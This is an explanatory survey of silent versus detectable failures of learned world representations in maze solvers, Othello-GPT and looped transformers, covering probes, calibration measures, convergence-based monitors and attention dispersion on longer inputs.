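# Silent and detectable failure of learned world representations on larger or unfamiliar inputs

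## What a silent failure is and how it is measured

Neural networks trained on mazes, board games or street routes often form a world representation, which is an internal record of facts such as where the walls are, which squares hold a disc, or which intersection a taxi has reached. This representation can become wrong when an input is larger than anything in training or built differently. It can also stay correct while the network stops using it properly. Either way, the network makes mistakes. A mistake is a silent failure if it comes without a warning, such as a drop in the network's confidence.

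Suppose a network trained on 9×9 mazes solves all of them and is then given a 69×69 maze. It marks a path and gives every cell on it a probability close to one, but the path is wrong. Nothing in the output distinguishes this answer from the earlier correct ones.

Real networks come close to this. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), recurrent networks, which repeat one block of computation many times, were trained on small mazes. They then solved about half of the large ones, or more than 70% with five extra repetitions. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) tested a later design called PI-Net, which repeats its computation until its internal state stops changing. PI-Net solved every 9×9 maze but lost accuracy above 59×59. Its internal state settled regardless of maze size, so a user who took settling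 as a sign that the network was working would have accepted the wrong answers too.

Confidence can mislead in the same way. Kim and No (2026), in *The Confidence Shortcut*, trained a small model that labels maze cells as on or off the path, starting with the cells it is most confident about. It solved 99.3% of mazes whose longest corridor had at least 4 cells, and 93.0% of those whose longest corridor had at least 60. Deep inside a long corridor, neither end is in view, so a stretch of the true path looks much like a dead end. Across the models they trained, the wrong cells formed one continuous path in 80% of the failures they analysed. When Kim and No hid one cell of a finished answer and had the model predict it again, accuracy barely improved, because the neighbouring wrong cells were still there to reinforce the error.

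### Reading a board inside Othello-GPT

A small model called Othello-GPT illustrates what it means to find a world representation inside a network. In Othello, two players place discs on an 8×8 board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the model on 20 million games of random legal play. Each game was given only as a list of squares, with no board, rules or colours. The model was trained on next-move prediction, which means assigning a probability to each of the 60 playable squares given the moves so far. Large language models learn from the same kind of task, with pieces of words in place of moves. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that we can infer little from the task itself about how a network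 performs it.

Othello-GPT's top choice was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorizing games does not explain this, because a model trained without any game that opens on square C5, a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of 0.02% on test games.

At each move, each of the model's eight layers produces 512 numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some fact about the world from these activations, here whether a given square is black, white or empty. Researchers train it on activations paired with the true boards, then test it on positions it has not seen. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer. Probes with one extra layer of computation got 1.7% wrong. On a copy of the network with random weights, the same probes got about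 26% wrong. This comparison matters because even a random network preserves some information about the moves.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues used an intervention. They picked one square, edited the activations until the probe's output for that square changed, and let the network finish its calculation. If the model uses this board, its predictions should now be the legal moves in the edited position. The predictions closely matched those moves, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game can reach.

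The poor result for linear probes depended on the labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, and a linear probe then reached 99.6% accuracy. Interventions also became simpler, since adding a single direction to the activations flipped a disc and left 0.10 errors per position. The paper also reports that, from about the middle of a game, the model often has the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the full board, which suggests it has a second method for finding them that does not need the whole board. Edits to the model's representation of the board still change its moves late in the game, so it probably uses both methods in parallel.

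Probes can pick up accidental correlations, and they do not show how a model arranges its information overall. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) raised both problems in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on Othello and compared their internal representations directly. The board features were highly similar across models, which makes it harder to dismiss the original result as an artefact of probing.

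A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labelled boards. It is a second network that converts the activations into a longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and can rebuild the originals from that list. Researchers hope each nonzero entry stands for one thing a person could name. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, use both tools on Othello-GPT to detect illegal moves.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "world model", turn all this into a definition. Let w be the state of the world, α(w) the input the network receives, and f₁ the part of the network that turns the input into activations. The activations contain a world model if some simple function g, usually a linear one, satisfies

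g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

where φ(w) is a simplified description of the world, such as a board. There is a further condition. The network has learned the model only if no equally simple function can read φ(w) straight off the input. In Othello this rules out something that looks impressive at first. Whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the move list, so a linear probe that finds the empty squares proves little. The colour of a disc depends on every capture since someone placed it, and no such shortcut exists.

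### Three faults behind one wrong answer

The output alone does not show why a network made an illegal move or chose a wrong path. The network may have encoded the wrong state, encoded the right state but failed to use it, or applied a procedure that does not suit the new input.

TaxiGPT is a transformer trained on random walks through Manhattan to predict a taxi's next turn. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) sorts the model's illegal turns, those the taxi's real position did not allow, by which intersection was most active inside the model at the time. In 25% of them, a wrong intersection was the most active. In another 24%, the correct intersection was the most active, and the paper calls these errors "silent slips". They are silent only to an observer who looks at just the most active intersection. They are also not purely failures to use a good map,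 because weaker activity for other intersections leaked into the output. Removing that noise eliminated 90% of the probability on illegal turns.

The best example of an unsuitable procedure is DT-Net, another maze solver that Knutson and colleagues examined. Its answers matched those of dead-end filling on 98.8% of about 143,000 test mazes. Dead-end filling blocks off dead ends, then the new dead ends this creates, and so on. In a maze without loops, this always leaves only the correct path. But a loop has no dead end, so it stays in the answer no matter how many times the step is repeated. The network seems to read the maze correctly, although this is inferred from the shape of its errors.

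How each fault appears depends on where one looks.

| Fault | Output confidence | Internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong state encoded | Can stay high if one wrong state dominates; may fall if several compete | A probe returns a wrong but plausible state, which only someone who knows the true state can recognise |
| Right state encoded but not used | Depends on what drove the output instead | A probe returns the right state; the fault shows only as a mismatch between state and answer |
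| Unsuitable procedure | Can stay high, since the procedure runs to its end | The state may be right and the computation may settle as usual |

Whether a failure is silent depends on the signal used to detect it. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, define a silent failure as a wrong prediction that receives a high score from a particular confidence function. They give the example of a classifier that mislabeled an image from an unfamiliar clinic. The classifier's highest output probability was low, so the error could be detected from that score. Another confidence score was high for the same prediction, so the error was silent by that measure.

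The usefulness of internal signals varies just as much. PI-Net settles on its wrong answers, so checking whether it has settled cannot detect them. The same check would work quite well on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) reports that in most of that model's failures on 30×30 mazes, the internal state never settles. In rarer cases, it settles on a false solution. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports 36 failures in 6,000 attempts at hard mazes. Three were timeouts, which are easy to detect. The other 33 were wrong answers, nearly all of them connected paths a few steps too long, and the network's conflict head, its built-in signal of contradiction, did not flag them.

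A failure is detectable when the chosen signal moves far enough from its normal range for an alarm to catch it without too many false alarms. The acceptable number of false alarms depends on the use.

### Putting numbers on confidence

Confidence here means the probability a model gives its own answer. A model is calibrated if that probability matches how often it is right: of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence (*When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) uses bins with equal numbers of answers), takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its share of the answers:

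ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers on small inputs, all at 95% confidence, and 95 are correct, so the ECE is zero. On 100 large inputs, only 40 are correct. If confidence is still 95%, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.55 and the failure is silent relative to confidence. If confidence has dropped to 45%, the gap is 0.05. An alarm that fires when confidence is below 70% would fire on every large input and none of the small ones, so the failure is detectable.

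Even a well-calibrated confidence score can't show which answers on large inputs are wrong if it is 45% for all of them. AUROC measures how well a score separates errors from correct answers. It is the chance that the score ranks a random error as more suspect than a random correct answer, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC doesn't require choosing an alarm threshold.

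| Batch of 100 answers | Correct | Confidence | ECE | AUROC within the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small inputs | 95 | 95% on all | 0 | 0.5 |
| Large inputs, confidence unmoved | 40 | 95% on all | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| Large inputs, confidence lower throughout | 40 | 45% on all | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Large inputs, confidence split | 40 | 90% on correct answers, 15% on wrong ones | 0.13 | 1 |

The last two rows have the same average confidence. The split model has the worse ECE but is far more useful, since a user could discard exactly the 60 wrong answers.

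In real tests, the better-calibrated method can be worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones. *CALIBER* (2026) trains language models to give their confidence before and after reasoning. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it had a higher AUROC than a rival method, DCPO-lite, but DCPO-lite had the lower ECE. Bungert and colleagues point out that even a perfectly calibrated classifier can produce many silent failures.

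### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

AUROC can also overstate how well a signal detects errors. When the 100 small inputs are pooled with the 100 large ones answered at a uniform 45% confidence, the AUROC is 0.81, but within each batch it is 0.5. The signal only separates large inputs from small ones, and the large inputs contain most of the errors. An alarm based on this signal would catch 60 of the 65 errors but also reject 40 correct answers.

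Detecting an unusual input and detecting an error are different tasks. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) tested output probability on both. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) argues that most research on detecting unfamiliar inputs states its purpose as catching a classifier's mistakes but measures only whether the method detects a change in the data.

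*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines a network's scope as the set of inputs on which it is right, and shows that this set only partly overlaps with the set of familiar inputs. One image classifier was right on 93.7% of ordinary test pictures and still on 80.4% after mild brightening, so an alarm that fired on the brightened pictures would mostly reject correct answers. Under the strongest brightening shown, accuracy fell to 37.9%, and the same alarm would mostly catch errors. The team also simulated a perfect detector of unusual images by using labels that marked which images were unusual. Even when the unusual images showed kinds of object the classifier had no category for, and so had to get wrong, the detector typically missed more than 7% of all errors, because the classifier also made mistakes on ordinary pictures. It missed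 more when the unusual images were distorted versions of familiar ones.

Existing detectors may not measure unusualness well. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that many of them wrongly treat high uncertainty, or a long distance from the training data in the network's internal space, as evidence that an input comes from a new distribution. Uncertainty can also be high for a familiar input that is hard to classify.

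After training on 9×9 mazes, DT-Net solved every 99×99 maze in the test, given enough repetitions. It solved 72% of 9×9 mazes whose starting cell had more than one open neighbour, a type its training set never included. An alarm based on maze size would flag every correct 99×99 answer and miss every error on the 9×9 mazes.

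## Building test inputs: larger mazes and differently structured mazes

Knutson and colleagues found DT-Net's failures on small mazes only because they changed more than the size of their mazes. A larger maze has longer paths, longer corridors and more junctions than a 9×9 one, and it may have more loops. To learn which difference makes a network fail, a tester has to change one property and hold the others at their training values.

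### Changing one property at a time

The test mazes came from the maze-dataset generator. It starts with a square grid of closed rooms and takes a random walk through them, opening a wall each time it enters an unvisited room and backtracking when it gets stuck. The result has exactly one route between any two rooms. In the image the network receives, each room is one pixel, and so is each wall or passage between rooms, so a maze with g rooms per side has 2g − 1 pixels per side. A 9×9 maze has 5×5 rooms, and a 99×99 maze has 50×50.

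DT-Net and PI-Net were trained on the same 50,000 mazes. All were 9×9 and had no loops, and every start was a dead end, meaning a room with one open neighbour. Knutson and colleagues varied these three properties separately. To vary size, they generated 100 mazes at each of ten sizes from 9×9 to 99×99. To vary the start, they let the generator choose almost any room. To add loops, they took finished mazes and opened each remaining wall between neighbouring rooms with probability p, a setting they call percolation.

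Each wall opened this way creates a loop, because the rooms on either side already had a route between them. A loop-free maze uses g² − 1 of the 2g(g − 1) possible passages, which leaves (g − 1)² walls, or 16 in a 9×9 maze and 2,401 in a 99×99 maze. At p = 0.01, about 15% of 9×9 mazes have a loop, while a 99×99 maze has 24 loops on average. Enlarging the mazes while keeping p at 0.01 would therefore change both size and structure, and it would be unclear which caused any errors.

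### How DT-Net and PI-Net performed

Let T be the block that a recurrent maze solver repeats. If d is the picture of the maze and u_j is the internal state after j repetitions, then

u_j = T(u_{j−1}, d)

A final layer turns the last state into a black-and-white picture with the path in white. The block receives the maze again at every repetition, or iteration, so the maze stays available however long the network runs. Training does not fix the number of iterations, so a user can allow more for a larger maze.

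In training, DT-Net ran for a random number of iterations and then had to reach the solution within a further random number of iterations. PI-Net comes from *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022). PI-Net uses an equation solver to look for a state u* that the block leaves unchanged, so that u* = T(u*, d), and takes its answer from that state. Each network has about 780,000 parameters. Knutson and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it was a valid path of the shortest possible length.

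| Test mazes | DT-Net accuracy | PI-Net accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Larger, up to 99×99 | 1.00 at every size, given 3,000 iterations | Near 1.00 at smaller sizes, lower above 59×59 |
| 9×9, start in almost any room | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| With loops | Falls steeply once p exceeds 0 | Nearly the same curve |

PI-Net was exactly as accurate after 1,000 iterations as after 3,000, so its errors on the largest mazes did not come from stopping early. On mazes with loops, running DT-Net for more than 30 iterations did not help.

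Some of the freer starts were still dead ends, which both networks handle well, so accuracy on starts with several open neighbours must have been lower than the 0.72 and 0.94 measured across all the freer starts. Accuracy fell further with each additional neighbour. The share of failures stayed about the same as these mazes grew, which suggests that the start caused the failures and size had little effect.

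### Why a loop stays in the answer

Dead-end filling, the procedure DT-Net's answers closely match, finds the correct path in loop-free mazes of any size. Testing only on larger loop-free mazes therefore could not have exposed the problem with loops.

In the small maze below, S is the start, T is the target, the other letters are rooms, dots are passages and # marks a wall.

```
S . B . C
# # . # .
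D . E . F
. # . # .
G # T # I
```

The shortest path is S–B–E–T. Dead-end filling works towards it in rounds:

1. Apart from S and T, which the procedure never fills, G and I are the only rooms with a single opening. It fills both.
2. D has now lost its passage to G and has one opening left, so the procedure fills D. F has lost I but still opens onto C and E, so it stays.
3. B, C, E and F each have at least two openings. There is nothing left to fill, and the procedure stops.

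The answer contains S, B, C, F, E and T, including the whole ring B–C–F–E. If there were a wall between C and F, C would be a dead end in round 1 and F in round 2, and only the correct path would remain.

Dead-end filling also leaves any loop away from the route unfilled, along with the corridor that leads to it. It therefore solves a maze only if the maze has no loops, which happens with probability (1 − p)^((g − 1)²). For 9×9 mazes, that is 85% at p = 0.01, 19% at p = 0.1 and 3% at p = 0.2. As p rises, the accuracy of a network that copies this procedure should fall about as quickly, which fits the steep fall in DT-Net's accuracy.

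This failure is easy to detect from the output picture. On a valid path, every cell except the two ends touches exactly two other path cells, but a leftover loop produces cells that touch three. This check doesn't require a known solution. It would miss other errors, such as a valid path that is longer than necessary. IT-Net, a simpler relative of PI-Net that Knutson and colleagues trained themselves, produced such a path on one looped maze.

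Dead-end filling does not explain everything DT-Net does. The procedure works from any start, yet DT-Net failed on some loop-free mazes when the start had several neighbours. Its mistakes were often in or right beside the start cell. So even DT-Net's near-perfect match with dead-end filling did not predict its behaviour under a different shift.

Knutson and colleagues also trained new networks on 9×9 mazes with loops. Raising p from 0 to 0.01 in training sharply improved accuracy across the whole range of test mazes, especially for DT-Net. But as p rose further, the networks became worse at extending to larger mazes, and the team could no longer identify a procedure behind the networks' answers. Training that helps with one kind of shift can make a network worse at handling another, so the new network needs to be tested on all of them.

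### Settling is a poor sign of correctness

Users of recurrent networks often stop the computation when the internal state stops changing. The usual measure is the residual, the distance between one state and the next:

r_j = ‖u_{j+1} − u_j‖₂

One could turn this into a monitor that raises an alarm whenever the residual doesn't get close to zero. To see how the networks behave in the long run, Knutson and colleagues ran them for 3,400 iterations on loop-free mazes with dead-end starts and examined the last 400 states. The table gives the number of mazes out of 100.

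| Maze size | DT-Net settles | DT-Net alternates between two states | DT-Net does something else | PI-Net settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 | 15 | 79 | 6 | 100 |
| 19×19 | 0 | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| 29×29 | 0 | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| 39×39 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 49×49 | 0 | 98 | 2 | 100 |
| 59×59 | 0 | 98 | 2 | 100 |

When DT-Net alternates between two states, its residual stays constant above zero. More rarely, the network jumps back and forth between two closed orbits, and the residual oscillates. Neither pattern makes the answer wrong, because the final layer can turn all of these states into the same correct picture. An alarm based on the residual would therefore reject every correct DT-Net answer on mazes of 19×19 or larger, while on PI-Net it would never fire, even for wrong answers.

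Watching the output instead of the internal state does not reliably reveal failure. DT-Net's answers to mazes with loops stopped changing after 30 iterations, even though most of them were wrong.

Newer designs have the same weakness. *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Zela, Maranjyan and colleagues, 2026) describes a looped network whose internal state can change direction but not length. The network has settled, and stops, when the next step would turn each part of the state by about 8° or less. On 1,000 difficult mazes, it settled 992 times but solved only 879, so at least 113 of the settled answers were wrong. Flagging runs that did not settle would have caught at most 8 of the 121 errors.

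Zela and colleagues found a more useful internal signal for Sudoku. They measured the angle between each cell's final state and the network's encoding of that cell's input. For cells with a given digit, the angle was about 52° on solved puzzles and 65° on unsolved ones, with almost no overlap. They report this separation only for Sudoku.

*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* examines why the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, also on Sudoku, settles on wrong answers. In one puzzle that it maps in detail, the network had two resting states, one right and one wrong, and went to whichever was nearer. The wrong one broke fewer Sudoku rules than the states around it, so small changes made the grid look worse. *Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026) also reports a few Sudoku puzzles where the model settled on a stable but wrong grid. It proposes checking the grid against the rules and restarting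 if it breaks any, which requires no answer key.

An input can also be unfamiliar because it is easier than the training data. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model was trained only on very hard Sudokus. When given a finished grid with one row or one cell blanked out, it often found the answer and then moved away from it, and it stayed stable on only about 75% of such puzzles. Adding partly solved copies of the training puzzles to the training set fixed this.

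### Does the starting state matter?

Anil and colleagues proposed a different test. They call a network path independent on an input if it ends up in the same state or cycle of states whatever internal state it starts from. A run that never settles into a single state can therefore still pass.

To measure this, they run the network on two inputs from its usual starting state, which gives final states z₁ and z₂. Then they run it again with the states swapped, so that input 1 starts from z₂ and input 2 starts from z₁. Call the new final states z₁′ and z₂′. The alignment score is

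A = ½ [cos(z₁, z₁′) + cos(z₂, z₂′)]

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two states. It equals 1 when they point in the same direction. In practice, the team used larger batches and ten starting states per input.

The score distinguishes accurate networks from inaccurate ones well. Anil and colleagues trained many networks with different depths, solvers and training settings, some on mazes and others on prefix sums. In the prefix-sum task, the network takes a string of zeros and ones and outputs, for each position, whether the number of ones so far is odd. On both tasks, networks with higher average scores were more accurate when they had enough iterations. On 13×13 mazes, a network that scored 0.32 was right 87% of the time, and one that scored 1.00 was always right. The link is less likely to be a coincidence because, on prefix sums, starting half of the training examples from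 random states raised both the score and accuracy, while a penalty on path independence lowered both.

To work as a monitor, the alignment score has to separate right from wrong answers within one network. Anil and colleagues tested this only on prefix sums, with strings of 16 to 256 bits. Correct answers mostly had high scores and wrong answers low ones, but the paper shows this in a histogram and gives no AUROC or false-alarm rate. Low scores almost always came from runs in which the solver diverged, and a large residual would have revealed those anyway. The score's advantage over the residual is that it stayed high for runs that ended in a cycle, which were usually right, so an alarm based on alignment would not flag them.

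It is unclear whether this carries over to mazes with a different structure. PI-Net was trained to be path independent, but it still failed on mazes with loops and on some with unusual starts. Knutson and colleagues report no alignment scores for those errors. An experiment by Zela and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that it does carry over. Their network pulls its state towards the input at every step, and they strengthened this pull in a trained Sudoku model. With a strong enough pull, runs from eight different starting states ended in the same state on each of 32 puzzles, but that state no longer solved the puzzle. The experiment changed the model rather than the input, but it shows that a path-independent network can still give wrong answers.

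### Looped transformers beyond their training depth

A looped transformer applies the same idea to language-model architecture by running one block of transformer layers repeatedly. Several 2026 papers examine what happens when such a model runs more loops than in training or receives longer inputs.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, changed the structure of the test graphs but kept their size fixed. Their simplified model predicts which points of a graph are connected, directly or through other points. They trained it with three loops on graphs made of eight separate chains of 4 points, then tested it on graphs made of two separate chains of 16, so both kinds had 32 points. With six loops, the model classified every pair of points correctly. With too few loops it missed connections, and with too many it classified unconnected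 points as connected.

The mathematics shows why extra loops do harm. After t loops, the state is

H_t = E + γ^((3^t − 1)/2) · (P^(3^t) − E)

Here P is a matrix that passes information from each point to its neighbours, and each loop triples the number of steps the information has travelled. E is a matrix with the same value everywhere, which stands for "everything is connected". The number γ is learned in training and ends up below 1 if three loops are not quite enough to finish the computation on the training graphs. As t grows, the power of γ shrinks to zero and the state approaches E. The model therefore settles on "everything is connected", which is wrong for any graph with separate parts.

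Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, found a similar decline in transformers that combine several facts to reach an answer. More loops allowed longer chains of reasoning, but too many made the predictions worse. In contrast, extra iterations never reduced DT-Net's accuracy on larger mazes. Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, proves that unless a network receives its input again at each loop, the states it settles into cannot depend strongly on that input.

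Two training runs that look equally good can behave very differently on longer inputs. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers to add binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and tested them on 20 to 60 digits. Some runs stayed accurate far beyond the training lengths, while others failed just past them. They also measured the flip rate, how often the answer changes from one loop to the next. Varying the number of loops at random during training lowered the flip rate and made the runs more alike. But a training method that learned when to stop sometimes stabilised a computation that still failed on longer inputs, so a low flip rate, like a low residual, shows that the answer has stopped changing but not that it is correct.

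Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, examined the internals of two looped designs that learned to follow chains of relations between entities. Training inputs had at most 12 tokens. One design keeps the current entity at a fixed position, and on inputs of length 30 its next-step accuracy fell to 5.5% for steps 12 to 19. Replacing the state at that position with one from a matching shorter input raised accuracy to 83.6%, which means the carried state caused much of the error.

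The other design passes the entity along from position to position, and there the entity could be decodable even when the model couldn't use it. After extra loops, the researchers could still decode one early entity correctly 96.9% of the time, but the model's score for the next step had dropped from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding a single direction to the activations raised the score to 0.698. A monitor that only checked whether the right entity was present would have missed this failure.

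Liang and colleagues found that the models rarely recovered from a mistake, so small error rates add up. If h_k is the chance of a first error at step k, the chance of getting through K steps without one is

S_K = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_K)

With a 2% risk of failure at every step, 80% of runs complete 11 steps and 56% complete 29. If the risk grows with length, as the weakening internal states suggest, the completion rate falls faster. But some tasks allow shortcuts that could let the models reach the right answer without representing every intermediate step.

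### Choosing a shift and checking it

These results suggest a procedure for building test inputs.

1. List everything the training generator kept constant or within a narrow range. For the mazes above, that means size, the number of loops and the number of open neighbours at the start. Include changes that make the task easier.
2. Change one property at a time, then try combinations. If a setting affects two properties, control the property itself. For example, fix the number of loops rather than p when changing the size.
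3. Measure the property on every training and test input. A test input lies outside training on that property only if no training input has the same value or, for something like path length, if it falls outside the training range. Remove the others or report them separately. At p = 0.1, 19% of 9×9 mazes still have no loop and belong with the ordinary ones.
4. Solve each test input with an exact algorithm, and accept every correct answer. A maze with loops can have several shortest paths.
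5. Rule out faults in the test set-up. PI-Net failed on every 49×49 maze when its equation solver had a memory limit of 40 steps, and did far better once Knutson and colleagues raised the limit to 1,000. Try different numbers of iterations, but choose the final number without looking at the test answers.
6. Repeat the test on several training runs, since one run may extend to longer inputs and the next may not.

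## Why longer inputs corrupt a transformer's internal state

Othello-GPT and TaxiGPT are transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. A transformer keeps a set of activations for every item in its input, such as a move or a turn, and passes information between items through attention, which gives some items more weight than others. To work out the colour of a disc, for example, Othello-GPT has to combine information from some earlier moves and ignore the others.

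An attention head gives each item a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and sums the items' information in those proportions. The softmax function produces the weights:

w_i = e^(s_i/T) / (e^(s_1/T) + … + e^(s_n/T))

Here s_i is the score of item i, n is the number of items and T is the temperature. The lower the temperature, the more weight goes to the highest-scoring item. At zero temperature, the head uses only that item, or shares the weight among items tied for the highest score.

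*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) distinguishes three ways attention fails as inputs grow. In dispersion, the weight spreads over more and more items. In loss of resolution, the scores are too imprecise to rank items that lie close together. In carried error, a network that repeats a computation passes small errors from one repetition to the next. All three can corrupt a world representation, but detecting each one would require monitoring a different quantity.

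### Dispersion

Suppose the correct item scores Δ higher than each of its n − 1 rivals, which all have the same score. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the correct item's term gives its weight:

w = 1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−Δ/T))

If Δ/T = 5, each incorrect item adds e^(−5), or about 0.0067, to the denominator. With 16 items, the incorrect ones add 0.10 in total, and the correct item gets 91% of the weight. With 4,096 items, they add 27.6, and the correct item gets only 3.5%. It still has the highest score by the same margin, but most of the head's output now comes from the incorrect items. Keeping the weight at 91% would require Δ/T to rise from 5 to 10.6.

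Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that this eventually happens in any transformer that meets four conditions:

- The input items come from a finite vocabulary.
- Every layer is either softmax attention or a continuous function applied to each item separately.
- The temperature is above zero.
- The attention head can draw on the whole input.

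Under these conditions, every weight in the head falls below any given positive threshold once the input is long enough. This is because a finite vocabulary and continuous layers keep the scores within fixed limits, however long the input. If the highest and lowest possible scores differ by δ, no weight can exceed e^(δ/T)/n for an input of length n at temperature T, and this bound shrinks to zero as n grows.

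How soon this matters depends on δ, the gap between a head's highest and lowest attention scores. Veličković and colleagues measured this gap in Gemma 2B, a small Google language model, on about 4,000 tokens of code. It averaged 5.69 across attention heads, and the largest was 14.78. At a temperature of 1 and that input length, a head with the average gap can put at most 7% of its weight on one token, while a head with the largest gap can put over 99% on one. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that every head fails at the lengths people use.

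Dispersion can erase information completely. For example, a one-head network might have to report the highest-ranked item in an input that contains a single *a* among many copies of *b*, where *a* outranks *b*. Once the weight on *a* is too small for the computer's number format to register, the head's output is the same as for an input containing only *b*. The network then answers *b*, which is wrong here but would be correct if the input contained only *b*, so no monitor reading the activations after this head could tell the error from a correct answer.

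Veličković and colleagues also trained a one-head network on sets of 5 to 16 items. Each item had a priority between 0 and 1 and belonged to one of ten classes. The task was to predict the class of the item with the highest priority. The network's accuracy was 98.6% on sets of 16 items, 81.3% on sets of 256 and 22.6% on sets of 4,096.

These results alone do not show that dispersion caused the errors. Mohsenvand isolated its effect with a different network for the same task, also trained on sets of at most 16 items. The network compares each item with the others and counts how many outrank it, so the correct item has a count of zero. With a soft count, which adds up graded comparisons instead of yes-or-no ones, accuracy fell to 42% at 4,096 items. With the same weights at zero temperature, which makes the comparisons yes-or-no, the network was right on at least 99.96% of sets at every size,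 so it had learned the right comparisons and the errors came from the soft count.

Mohsenvand found the same pattern in the card game SET, where the network must decide whether any two cards on the table complete a set with the card in hand. A table of 8 cards has 28 pairs, and a table of 364 has 66,066. Six networks trained on 8 cards averaged 72.0% accuracy on 364. Multiplying their scores by eight, which is the same as dividing the temperature by eight, raised the average to 99.7%.

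The margin needed grows with the logarithm of n, so one remedy is to multiply the scores by log n. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) studies this remedy in language models that search growing collections of documents, and identifies dispersion as the cause of failure in that setting.

A monitor could look for dispersion by measuring attention entropy, which shows how widely a head spreads its weight:

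H = −(w_1 log w_1 + … + w_n log w_n)

The entropy is zero when one item has all the weight and log n when all items have equal weight. Since the maximum rises with n, *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) divides the entropy by log n, which makes inputs of different sizes comparable. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) defines complete dispersion as this ratio approaching 1 as n grows. For the earlier example with Δ/T = 5, the values are:

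| Items | Weight on the correct item | Entropy | Entropy ÷ log n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 256 | 0.37 | 4.16 | 0.75 |
| 4,096 | 0.035 | 8.18 | 0.98 |

The ratio works well here because the head is supposed to pick one item. It would raise false alarms on a head that is supposed to average many items, and on the input containing only *b*, where all the weights are equal but the answer is correct.

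There is little evidence that attention entropy can identify wrong answers. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, studied language models working through puzzles that require long sequences of exact operations. Attention entropy rose by 0.023 bits per step, and its correlation with accuracy was between −0.68 and −0.74, but they estimate that rising entropy accounts for only about 11% of the growth in the error rate. Entropy and errors both increase with the number of steps, so the correlation does not show that entropy can distinguish right from wrong answers to puzzles of the same length.

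An alarm based on attention entropy would have missed at least one failure. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) reports nearly the same attention entropy in a condition where language models miscounted repeated words as in one where they did not.

### Loss of resolution

Zero temperature removes dispersion, but it can't correct scores that rank the items wrongly. Mohsenvand also trained the ordinary softmax network from Veličković and colleagues' experiment. At 4,096 items it was right on 17.6% of sets, and reading it at zero temperature raised this only to 36.3%. Mohsenvand's networks did worse than the published ones, by up to 18.5 percentage points at some sizes, so he uses them to find the cause of the failure rather than to measure its size.

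The cause was a small bias in the scores. An item's score rose with its priority, as it should, but the network also added an offset that depended on the item's class. These offsets were equivalent to priority differences of 0.0019 to 0.0060, where priorities range from 0 to 1. With 16 random priorities, the top two differ by 0.059 on average, so an offset this small rarely changes the winner and training does little to remove it. With 4,096 priorities, the average difference is only 0.00024, and the offsets are roughly 8 to 25 times as large.

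Suppose the best item has a priority of 0.9998 and another has 0.9995, but the second item's class adds 0.003 to its score. The second item then scores 1.0025 and gets all the weight at zero temperature. These class offsets alone predicted each network's zero-temperature accuracy at 4,096 items to within half a percentage point, which is strong evidence that they caused the errors.

This may also explain why a remedy Veličković and colleagues proposed helped so little. Their method measures a head's entropy and lowers the temperature when the weight is too spread out. It raised accuracy at 4,096 items from 22.6% to 24.9%. They warn that lowering the temperature can reduce accuracy if the wrong item has the highest score.

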